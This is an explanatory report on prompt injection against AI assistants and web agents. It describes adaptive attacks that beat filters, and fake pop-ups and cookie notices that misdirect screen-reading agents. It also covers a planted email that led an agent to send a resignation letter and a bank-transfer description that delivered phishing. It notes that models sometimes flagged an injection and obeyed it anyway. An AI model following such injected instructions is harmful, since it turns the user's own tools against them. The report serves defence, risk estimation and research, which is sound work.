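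Nasr and colleagues attacked each defence with methods suited to it, including automated search, reinforcement learning and a competition with more than 500 people. They succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, including Google's commercial filter, Model Armor, protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. In selected scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in all of them.

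A low score against fixed attacks says little about adaptive ones because it is an average. If a test contains *n* attacks and attack *i* succeeds with probability *q*ᵢ, the expected score is

(*q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

After a few tries, an adaptive attacker can keep using the best attack, whose success rate is the largest of *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. If 99 of the 100 attacks in a test never work and one always does, the average success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who finds the one that works will succeed every time.

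Attackers can also use attacks that aren't in the test. Developers often design a defence using known attacks, so the test partly measures whether the defence detects the examples it was built to stop. Nasr and colleagues found that many of the attacks that beat filters looked like ordinary office messages, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block genuine messages.

The study is a limited guide to crime because its attackers had plenty of computing power and often knew how the defence worked, and some had access to the model's internals. The researchers wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not what resources that would take. They still consider filters worth using because filters are easy to install and stop careless attackers.

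Those attacks all used text. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, ran a similar test with pop-ups on web pages. A typical pop-up displayed a message that the agent's session had expired and a sign-in button that led to the attacker's site. The attack succeeded only if the agent typed something into the sign-in form, granted a permission or downloaded a file before the defence raised an alarm. The attacker knew how the defence worked and had ten tries at each page.

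Adapted attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on average, both against an agent that saw only screenshots and against one that also received a list of the page's buttons and boxes. The original, fixed pop-ups had already succeeded about 78 and 81 per cent of the time, so adapting them mattered less than the 92 per cent average suggests. Most of the defences never identified an ordinary-looking pop-up as a threat.

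Adapting the attack helped most against SnapGuard, a detector that examines the screenshot. Its alarms came mainly from a check on the page's visual complexity, which attackers could pass by changing the page's appearance. Adapting raised the attack success rate from 24 to 78 per cent for the screenshot agent and from 16 to 81 per cent for the other agent.

The researchers also retrained another detector on their own pop-ups. It stopped every attack, apparently in a test with the fixed versions, but raised false alarms on 39 per cent of harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 77 per cent for the other agent. Few people would keep a browser assistant that interrupted its work so often. The agents used a small open model, so the percentages don't apply to commercial products, but a company that sells a detector faces the same trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms.

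One recent defence, described in *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026), held up better against adaptive attackers. It converts every email, file and web page into an image before the model reads it, and leaves only the trusted instructions as text. The researchers chose this approach because, when they gave six models two conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image, the models were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the typed one.

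Two automated attackers and seven human experts, who spent a total of 144 hours, tested a defence that converts text to pictures. In a simulated banking test, the share of the attacker's goals that at least one attack achieved fell from 98 to 9.5 per cent on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83 to 31 per cent on GPT-5.4 mini. Converting the text to speech instead worked about as well. On a test of software repairs, however, the share of tasks completed fell by 9 to 10 percentage points for both models, probably because they had to copy code exactly from a picture.

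The researchers state that this defence gives no protection when the attacker supplies the image. It also relies on models being less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, which may not last. Further training on harmless instructions written in images weakened this tendency, so companies that train models to act on screenshots might unintentionally weaken it too.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

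Some defences are designed on the assumption that an attack will eventually fool the model. David C recommends safeguards built from ordinary software, which applies a fixed rule whatever the model has read. He also cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes material from someone, its powers should drop to those of that person. For example, if you wouldn't let a stranger send files from your mailbox, an assistant shouldn't be able to send them while reading that stranger's email.

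Many products ask the user to confirm consequential actions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which the company's automated attacker planted an email in an inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the chief executive a resignation letter. The user could have stopped it if the agent had first shown the letter and asked for approval.

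Confirmation requests work only if people read them, and someone who has approved twenty harmless ones may not look closely at the next. OpenAI advises users to check the requests carefully but gives no figure for how often users notice a harmful one. Confirmation also doesn't help when the harm is in the answer itself, such as a summary that leaves out the date of a residents' meeting.

A business can also restrict where an agent sends data, for example to a list of approved sites. *Operationalizing CaMeL (2025)* points out that if the agent is allowed to send email at all, an injection can still make it send private data in a plausible message. A stricter rule would have to depend on where each piece of data came from and who is about to receive it.

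CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, enforces rules of that kind. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security (2025)* describes its parts. When a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice and email the total to their accountant, one model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the invoice, extract the total, look up the accountant's address and send the email. A second model reads the invoice but has no tools, so it can only return a total. An ordinary program carries out the plan, records where each value came from and checks the rules before each step.

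If the invoice contains an instruction to send the user's bank statements to somebody else, CaMeL doesn't follow it, however it is worded, because the plan has no such step. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in text, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed a similar share of the users' tasks.

The protection doesn't ensure that what the second model returns is true, so a dishonest plumber could still get a false total into the email. *Can CaMeLs Talk? (2026)* states more generally that untrusted material can influence which branch of the plan the agent takes but can't add a new one. If the plan is to pay the invoice when it is overdue and file it otherwise, the plumber can trigger the payment by lying about the date.

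### When the untrusted content is the screen

CaMeL's planner can work without access to the invoice because the functions of its tools are defined in advance. A screen-reading agent normally uses each screenshot to choose where to click. Giving the planner those screenshots would let an attacker send it instructions directly, but withholding them would force it to plan without any information about the screen.

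In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried the second option. Their planner writes the whole plan before the agent looks at anything, with alternatives for what might appear. A separate vision model then answers narrow questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where the search box is, and the program follows the matching branch. The plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches for the office tasks.

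The researchers report that the design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had evidently completed without the separation, and counted a task as completed if any of five separate plans succeeded. With one plan per task, the figure was 28 per cent, which is closer to what a user would get unless the product could tell which plan had worked. Stronger planners did better, so newer models would probably lose less performance.

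The separation held in one respect, since nothing on the screen could add a step to the plan. But the checks CaMeL makes before each step are hard to apply to mouse clicks. A program can compare a command to email a named person with a rule, because the command has a clear meaning. The effect of a click depends on what is at that point on the screen, so the same click might close a notice, delete a file or open an attacker's website.

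Foerster and colleagues exploited this with an advertisement designed to look like a cookie notice. The agent's plan was to close any cookie notice, so the vision model located the fake one and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code stopped only some versions of the advertisement. Other models, asked for a second opinion, struggled to block fake notices without also blocking real ones. A perturbation attack on an advertisement also got past these checks.

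The separation therefore limits an attacker much less when the untrusted content is a screenshot, though the attacker can still only misdirect steps that the user's task already requires. For example, the attacker could misdirect a payment if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but not if the user asked it to look up a train time.

### Whether the problem can be solved

In its December 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It hoped to keep making attacks harder and more expensive. Two weeks earlier, David C had similarly argued that because language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, defenders can only make attacks less likely or less harmful. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he wrote, it may not be a good use for a language model.

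The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection with scams because people can learn to recognise a scam, but only OpenAI can fix its model. The comparison therefore seems to shift responsibility to users. That is a fair point about who is responsible, but it doesn't show that a complete fix exists.

The results from 2026 look much better than these statements suggest. In their developers' tests, OpenAI's Dots resisted every hostile email, and Claude Opus 5, with auto mode on, resisted every browser attack. But Wallace and colleagues, whose method helped produce OpenAI's recent gains, call robustness "far from solved".

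Both views can be right, because a success rate of zero covers only the inputs that testers tried, while calling the problem solved, as developers can with SQL injection, is a claim about every possible input. A model could resist every attack in a test and still have a weakness that nobody has found, or that only a very well-equipped attacker could find. For example, Opus 5 had a low attack success rate on Anthropic's coding test, but not against the attacker that had trained on the same scenarios.

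In practice, the disagreement is about how hard the remaining attacks are to find and how long each one keeps working. Prompt injection could become a minor problem without being solved if an attack takes months of expert work and the developer blocks it within a day. But a very low average success rate won't protect users if one attack is easy to find and works on thousands of their assistants before anyone notices. Near-zero success rates would be stronger evidence for the optimistic view if they held up against outsiders who knew the defences, had months to work and could use images and audio as well as text.

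## The evidence needed to judge the risk to users and businesses

Someone deciding whether to let an agent read their mail needs to estimate the likely harm, and an attack success rate is only part of that estimate. For example, Anthropic's chart for its browser agent shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded out of those each model encountered. It doesn't show how often a user's agent would encounter an attack or how much the user would lose if one succeeded.

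The expected harm over a year is

*N* × *s* × (1 − *c*) × *L*,

where *N* is the number of hostile items the model meets, *s* is the chance that one succeeds, *c* is the share of successes that somebody catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from each of the others.

Nearly all the published measurements are of *s*, and most of those are for text. Rough counts of *N* exist for text on public web pages, but hardly any exist for private mail, photographs or recordings. Evidence about *L* comes from a few cases, such as the theft from Grok's wallet. The security company Forcepoint, whose findings Help Net Security reported, points out that an attack's impact grows with what the AI is allowed to do, so *L* can differ between customers who use the same model.

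The closest published evidence on *c* covers mistakes rather than attacks. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to mix up, then counted unwanted outcomes. Adding a policy on when to ask the user for approval cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

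These figures don't show how often a real person would spot and refuse a harmful request. Willison, whom VentureBeat quotes, thinks it is unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". If he is right, a product that relies on its users to notice attacks will have a low *c*.

Even a very small *s* adds up. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of indirect injections, a failure rate of 0.21 per cent. If each hostile item counts as one of OpenAI's queries and the items are independent, the chance of at least one success over *n* items is

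1 − 0.9979ⁿ.

That is about 19 per cent over 100 items and 88 per cent over 1,000.

Those two percentages assume that injections succeed independently of one another. A thousand items produce 2.1 successes on average even without that assumption, so the expected harm is the same. But if the successes are clustered, perhaps because one particular wording nearly always works, most users will have none and a few will have several.

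### Three users

The table applies the formula to three imaginary customers. Its only measured number is OpenAI's 0.21 per cent, and applying that to shopping pages and invoices is an assumption. The 50 per cent for photographs is close to the 47 per cent that *Repeat-After-Me* reported for optimised pictures on two unprotected models.

| | Person who uploads photographs to a chatbot | Shopper whose agent can pay | Firm that processes invoices |
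|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile items met in a year | 2 (assumed) | 50 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) |
| Chance that each one succeeds | 50% (assumed) | 0.21% (assumed to apply) | 0.21% (assumed to apply) |
| Successes caught in time | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 80% (assumed) |
| Loss from each of the others | £10 (assumed) | £200 (assumed) | £20,000 (assumed) |
| Expected loss in a year | £5 | £10.50 | £840 |

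An attack on the person with the photographs is about 240 times as likely to succeed as an attack on the shopper, yet that person's expected loss is half as large, because a chatbot that can only answer questions has few ways to cost its user money. An estimated loss of £10 would be far too low for some attacks, such as one that uses a doctored photograph of a medicine label.

The firm's expected loss depends heavily on the success rate for instructions in scanned invoices on a current product, which nobody has published. If that rate were 5 per cent instead of 0.21 per cent, the expected loss would rise from £840 to £20,000.

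The average loss of £840 a year can also mislead, because the firm has about a 4 per cent chance of at least one uncaught fraud in a year and loses nothing in most years. A large company can treat £840 as a running cost, but a small one might not survive losing £20,000 at once.

For anyone who insures or compensates many users, the risk also depends on whether attacks are related. Ten thousand shoppers like the one in the table would together suffer about 525 losses a year on average. If the attacks were unrelated, that number would be fairly steady. But Anthropic points out that a single instruction on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it, so an insurer might see few claims for years and then thousands in a week.

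For medical images, missed diagnoses are a better measure of harm than money. Suppose a hospital uses a model to read 10,000 scans that show cancer, and an attacker has doctored one of them (both numbers are assumed). In Clusmann and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o missed 22 per cent of cancers in untouched images. At that rate, it would miss about 2,200 cancers without any attack, and the attack would add less than one on average. A hospital with those numbers should worry first about the model's ordinary mistakes, although the attack could still seriously harm the targeted patient.

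### Attackers choose how often to attack

The formula treats *N* as fixed, but attackers will try more often if attacks are cheap and profitable. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a very cheap one. They work for Blue41, which sells security for AI agents, and were testing the assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the transfer description. When the customer asks to see recent transactions, the assistant reads the description and delivers a convincing phishing message inside the bank's app.

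Assuming each successful fraud earned the attacker €100, the transfers would pay for themselves if more than one in 5,000 led to a fraud. The injection itself would need to work more often than that, because the customer would also have to fall for the phishing. Still, a success rate that looks negligible on a system card could make the attack profitable, unless the bank noticed thousands of tiny transfers with strange descriptions.

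The value of *s* also depends on the attacker. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 per cent of attacks is effectively worthless for security, because an attacker will look for the ones it misses. This is persuasive for a bank, whose attackers can open an account and practise on the same assistant. It is too pessimistic for a shopper whose agent comes across crude, untargeted instructions on web pages, because a filter that stops 99 per cent of those would prevent most of the loss. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to state which kind of attacker they assume.

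### What zero failures can prove

Anthropic recorded no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. If the true rate of failure were *p* per scenario, the chance of a perfect result would be

(1 − *p*)¹²⁹.

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 0.023.

The 3/*n* rule gives the same answer because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The true rate may well be zero or close to it, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a rate of 2 per cent.

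That difference would matter to some customers. If an agent with a 2.3 per cent failure rate faced 100 comparable situations, with an attacker who had ten tries in each, it would have a 90 per cent chance of failing at least once. To lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and about 30,000 to lower it to 0.01 per cent.

Even the 2.3 per cent limit holds only if the trials resemble the attacks that customers will face. A criminal could find a situation that none of the 129 trials covers, and no statistical method can correct for a kind of attack that was never tested.

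The calculation also fails if the developer changes the product until it passes the same test. Suppose testers find three failures in 129 scenarios, the developer fixes them, and the testers run the same scenarios again with no failures. The second result shows that the fixes work on those three scenarios, but it doesn't justify a limit of 2.3 per cent on the failure rate in new scenarios, because the developer chose the fixes after seeing the test.

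OpenAI makes a similar point about its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. On 9 September 2026, it added a note to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to its prompt injection results.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a test that gives the leading current products the same malicious instruction as text, in a picture and in speech. The closest experiment, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), compared text formats. The researchers collected 100 different injections from real web pages, gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary. The models obeyed the injection 3.9 per cent of the time when given the page as plain text, 1.1 per cent when given either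 its HTML code or a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it, and 0.2 per cent when given the server's whole response.

The instructions, the models and the user's request were the same each time, so the format made the difference. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that the code reveals that the author hid the text from human readers, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page. A similar comparison between media would show whether an instruction is more or less dangerous in a photograph than in an email.

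Such a study could start with 100 scenarios, each with a user's request, a harmful goal and one place where a stranger could put something. The testers would deliver the instruction in five forms:

- as ordinary text
- as readable words in an image
- as hidden words in an image
- as a perturbation
- as speech

A perturbation contains no words, so researchers would have to keep the goal the same instead of the wording. They would also ask each model, in a separate conversation, to transcribe the readable words, the hidden words and the speech. Otherwise a model that couldn't make out the instruction would look as safe as one that understood it but didn't follow it.

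Researchers should test the products people use, with safeguards on and off. A customer of a finished app needs the result with safeguards on. A business that builds its own service on a developer's model may not get the same safeguards, so the result with safeguards off matters to it. Outsiders can seldom turn a product's safeguards off, so testing without them would need the developer's help.

Human and automated attackers would be free to adapt their attacks to each product and its safeguards. The study should state how many attempts and working hours they get, and allow the same for every form of attack. Perturbations take longer to prepare than typed sentences, so they would look less dangerous than they are if testers gave up on them early. The attackers should practise on one set of scenarios and be scored on another, and the results should include failed drafts of attacks.

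Running each scenario both with the attack and with a clean picture or recording would show how much of the damage comes from the attack. Even with the approval policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3 per cent of OpenAI's workplace tests, and OpenAI doesn't mention any planted instructions in those tests. If testers had added an injection and counted every unauthorised transaction as a successful attack, they would have blamed the attacker for some of the agent's own mistakes. They could correct for this by subtracting the rate of unauthorised transactions in the clean runs.

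Other controls should contain an instruction that the user wants the model to follow, such as a line on a form asking for block capitals. Without them, a product could get a perfect score by ignoring everything it reads. The testers should also record whether the model finished the user's task. When Khodayari and colleagues gave models the server's whole response, the models rarely followed the injection, but 25.8 per cent of the runs ended in an error because the input was too long for some models. These errors partly explain the injection's low success rate in that format.

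The study should score the harmful action and its concealment separately, because a user who learns of a bad payment in time can call the bank. A warning from the model doesn't prove that it resisted the injection, since Khodayari and colleagues found six replies in which a model identified the injection and followed it anyway.

Studies need large samples to detect small differences in success rates. Distinguishing reliably between rates of 1 and 2 per cent takes about 2,300 independent attempts for each. Testing 100 scenarios 25 times each would give 2,500 attempts, but attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so adding scenarios would help more than repeating each one more often.

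Testers would also need to repeat at least part of the study after each update, because a newer model can be easier to attack. VentureBeat reported that, in Anthropic's May 2026 card, 5.9 per cent of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview without safeguards. In the July card, the rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7 per cent, about five times as high. The test appears to have been the same, since both cards give Opus 4.8 a rate of 31.5 per cent in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each.

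Safeguards change as well. Opus 4.8's rate with safeguards was 0.5 per cent in May and 0.08 per cent with auto mode in July, although the model was the same. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026), of Google's generative AI security team, writes that companies don't solve this problem once and move on.

### Counting hostile content, incidents and losses

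An experiment can measure *s*, and perhaps part of *c* if it includes real users. The other factors need data from ordinary use.

Khodayari and colleagues also made the best published estimate of how often an agent might meet an injection on the web. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for phrases typical of injections and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 120,000. If we assume an agent reads 100 random pages a day, it would meet an injection about once every three years.

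Most people don't browse at random, and the rate was lower on the most popular sites and higher on some job and shopping sites. The 9,676 pages came from only 285 hosts, so an agent working on one of those hosts might encounter injections every day. Most of the injections were not attempts at theft. Khodayari and colleagues counted about 15,400 across all their sources. Roughly 1,500 were meant to manipulate somebody's reputation, and about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems.

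Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because they could have missed disguised or non-English instructions. Their scan, like Google's, covered little of social media and did not cover text inside images. Google has said it will study injections on social media separately, which would fill part of this gap if the study includes images.

Developers could produce better counts from their own traffic. Anthropic's products already run classifiers that flag likely injections in what the model reads. OpenAI monitors every request in which an outside customer's Astra agent uses tools, although it designed this monitoring to catch misbehaviour by the model. For each medium, either company could publish how many items it checked, how many were hostile, how many attacks succeeded and how many it stopped before they did any damage.

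Raw totals from classifiers would not be enough. People would have to check a sample of what a classifier flagged, because about half of the phrases that matched in Khodayari and colleagues' search were not real injections. They would also have to check a sample of what it let through. Otherwise, a company whose classifier missed most attacks would report very few.

Confirmed incidents and losses are harder to collect because victims may not know that an AI caused them. Insurers could help because they see claims that never reach the news, and they could ask on their claim forms whether an AI system read the fraudulent invoice or made the payment. Their records would leave out people without insurance and losses too small to claim, but would give *L* in money, which laboratory tests can't.

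Near misses would be more plentiful. The Bunq case is one, because the testers found the flaw in the assistant and reported no stolen money. VentureBeat describes another from early 2026. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, researchers at the company PromptArmor hid an instruction in a document and got Cowork to send confidential files to an outsider without anyone's approval. Reports like these don't give a rate, but a shared register of them would help businesses see which situations keep causing trouble, as the aviation industry learns from near collisions.

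Some customers can test for themselves, as Bunq did by hiring Blue41. A firm could put harmless instructions in its own invoices, such as a request to add a certain word to the summary, and count how often its assistant follows them. This would give the success rate for the firm's own documents and safeguards, which cannot be found in a system card. The test instructions are likely to be weaker than a determined attacker's, so the measured rate would be a minimum.

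A firm should also find out whether it could detect a real attack. Proofpoint found criminals advertising tools for hiding instructions in emails and documents. In response, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) advises organisations to check whether their records would let them investigate an agent that has gone beyond its task. A firm that keeps no record of what its assistant read and did can't count or report its own incidents.

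VentureBeat advises buyers to ask every supplier for attack success rates by type of use and number of attempts, and to commission an independent test before deployment. When it compared the developers in February 2026, only Anthropic published such rates. OpenAI gave benchmark scores for GPT-5.2, and Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant than earlier models without giving absolute rates. Unlike a person with a £20 subscription, a large customer can make its purchase conditional on getting these rates.

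### What regulators can demand

Of the laws considered here, the European Union's grant the strongest relevant powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the Commission, developers of any such models that pose systemic risks must evaluate them, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity.

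Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to request the documents that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to check that they are complying with the Act. The Commission could presumably use this power to obtain unpublished prompt injection tests, including results for images and audio. It can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

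*Article 92* allows the European Commission to evaluate a model either to check compliance when the information it has obtained is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, specifies what access the Commission can request, including access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can request as much access as the developer's own employees have. Experts could probably then compare the model with its safeguards on and off, and test perturbation attacks, which normally require inside knowledge of the model.

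The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of the testers' actions. Otherwise, the developer could train its next model on the injection attacks it recorded.

When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against Gray Swan, which has the most relevant experience but also supplies Anthropic with an automated attacker. The rule doesn't automatically exclude such a company, but a university group or government institute might qualify more easily.

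In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A single flaw in a shopping agent seems unlikely to meet that test, but an attack that could spread through millions of mailboxes might.

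These powers are of limited help to anyone judging their own risk. Articles 91 and 92 don't require the Commission to publish what it finds, and its experts have to protect business secrets. The powers also apply to models, while much of a product's protection comes from the software around the model, which another company may have built. The duty to report serious incidents probably won't produce a count of small thefts or misleading summaries.

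Government institutes elsewhere rely more on cooperation. VentureBeat reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information about the security of AI agents in January 2026, but such a request doesn't oblige companies to share their test results. The US and UK institutes have the full data from Gray Swan's competition because Dziemian and colleagues chose to share it with them. The institutes could use it to run the same attacks on each new model and publish how often they succeed.

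### Cost, secrecy and help to attackers

Developers could reasonably object to the cost of collecting this evidence, but it would probably be small compared with what they already spend on testing. A study of six products, with five forms of attack, 100 scenarios, 25 attempts at each and safeguards both on and off, would need 150,000 attempts. Gray Swan's competition produced about 272,000 attempts for $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents each. Its full cost was higher because somebody also had to build the scenarios and pay for the models, and the proposed study would need specialists to create good perturbation or speech attacks.

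Repeating the study would cost more than running it the first time, because developers now release models every few weeks. To limit the cost, testers could run a small part of the study after each update and the whole study once a year. Firms could also share the cost. The invoice firm in the example has an expected loss of £840 a year and would never pay for such research alone, but 10,000 similar firms would have a combined expected loss of £8.4 million a year.

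Confidentiality is a harder problem for field data than for experiments, because field data includes users' emails and photographs, and users may not want anyone to read them to count attacks. Details of a classifier could also help a competitor. But most of the useful results are totals, and a company can publish the number of hostile items per million without publishing the items themselves. Customers would still have to trust the company's count unless an outside auditor could see some of the underlying data. The Commission's confidentiality rules show one way to provide that access, through named experts who accept a legal duty to protect what they see.

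Publishing attacks could help criminals, which is why Gray Swan released only 95 of those from its competition. The proposed study could likewise withhold its attacks and publish only their success rates. Even the rates would show criminals where to put their effort if, for example, attacks in speech worked ten times as often as attacks in text on a particular product.

That is a good reason to give the developer a short period to fix a serious weakness before publication, as security researchers often do, but a weaker reason to keep the rates secret permanently. A criminal can buy a subscription and test which attacks work. Most customers have neither the time nor the skill to do this, so permanent secrecy would leave them knowing less than their attackers.
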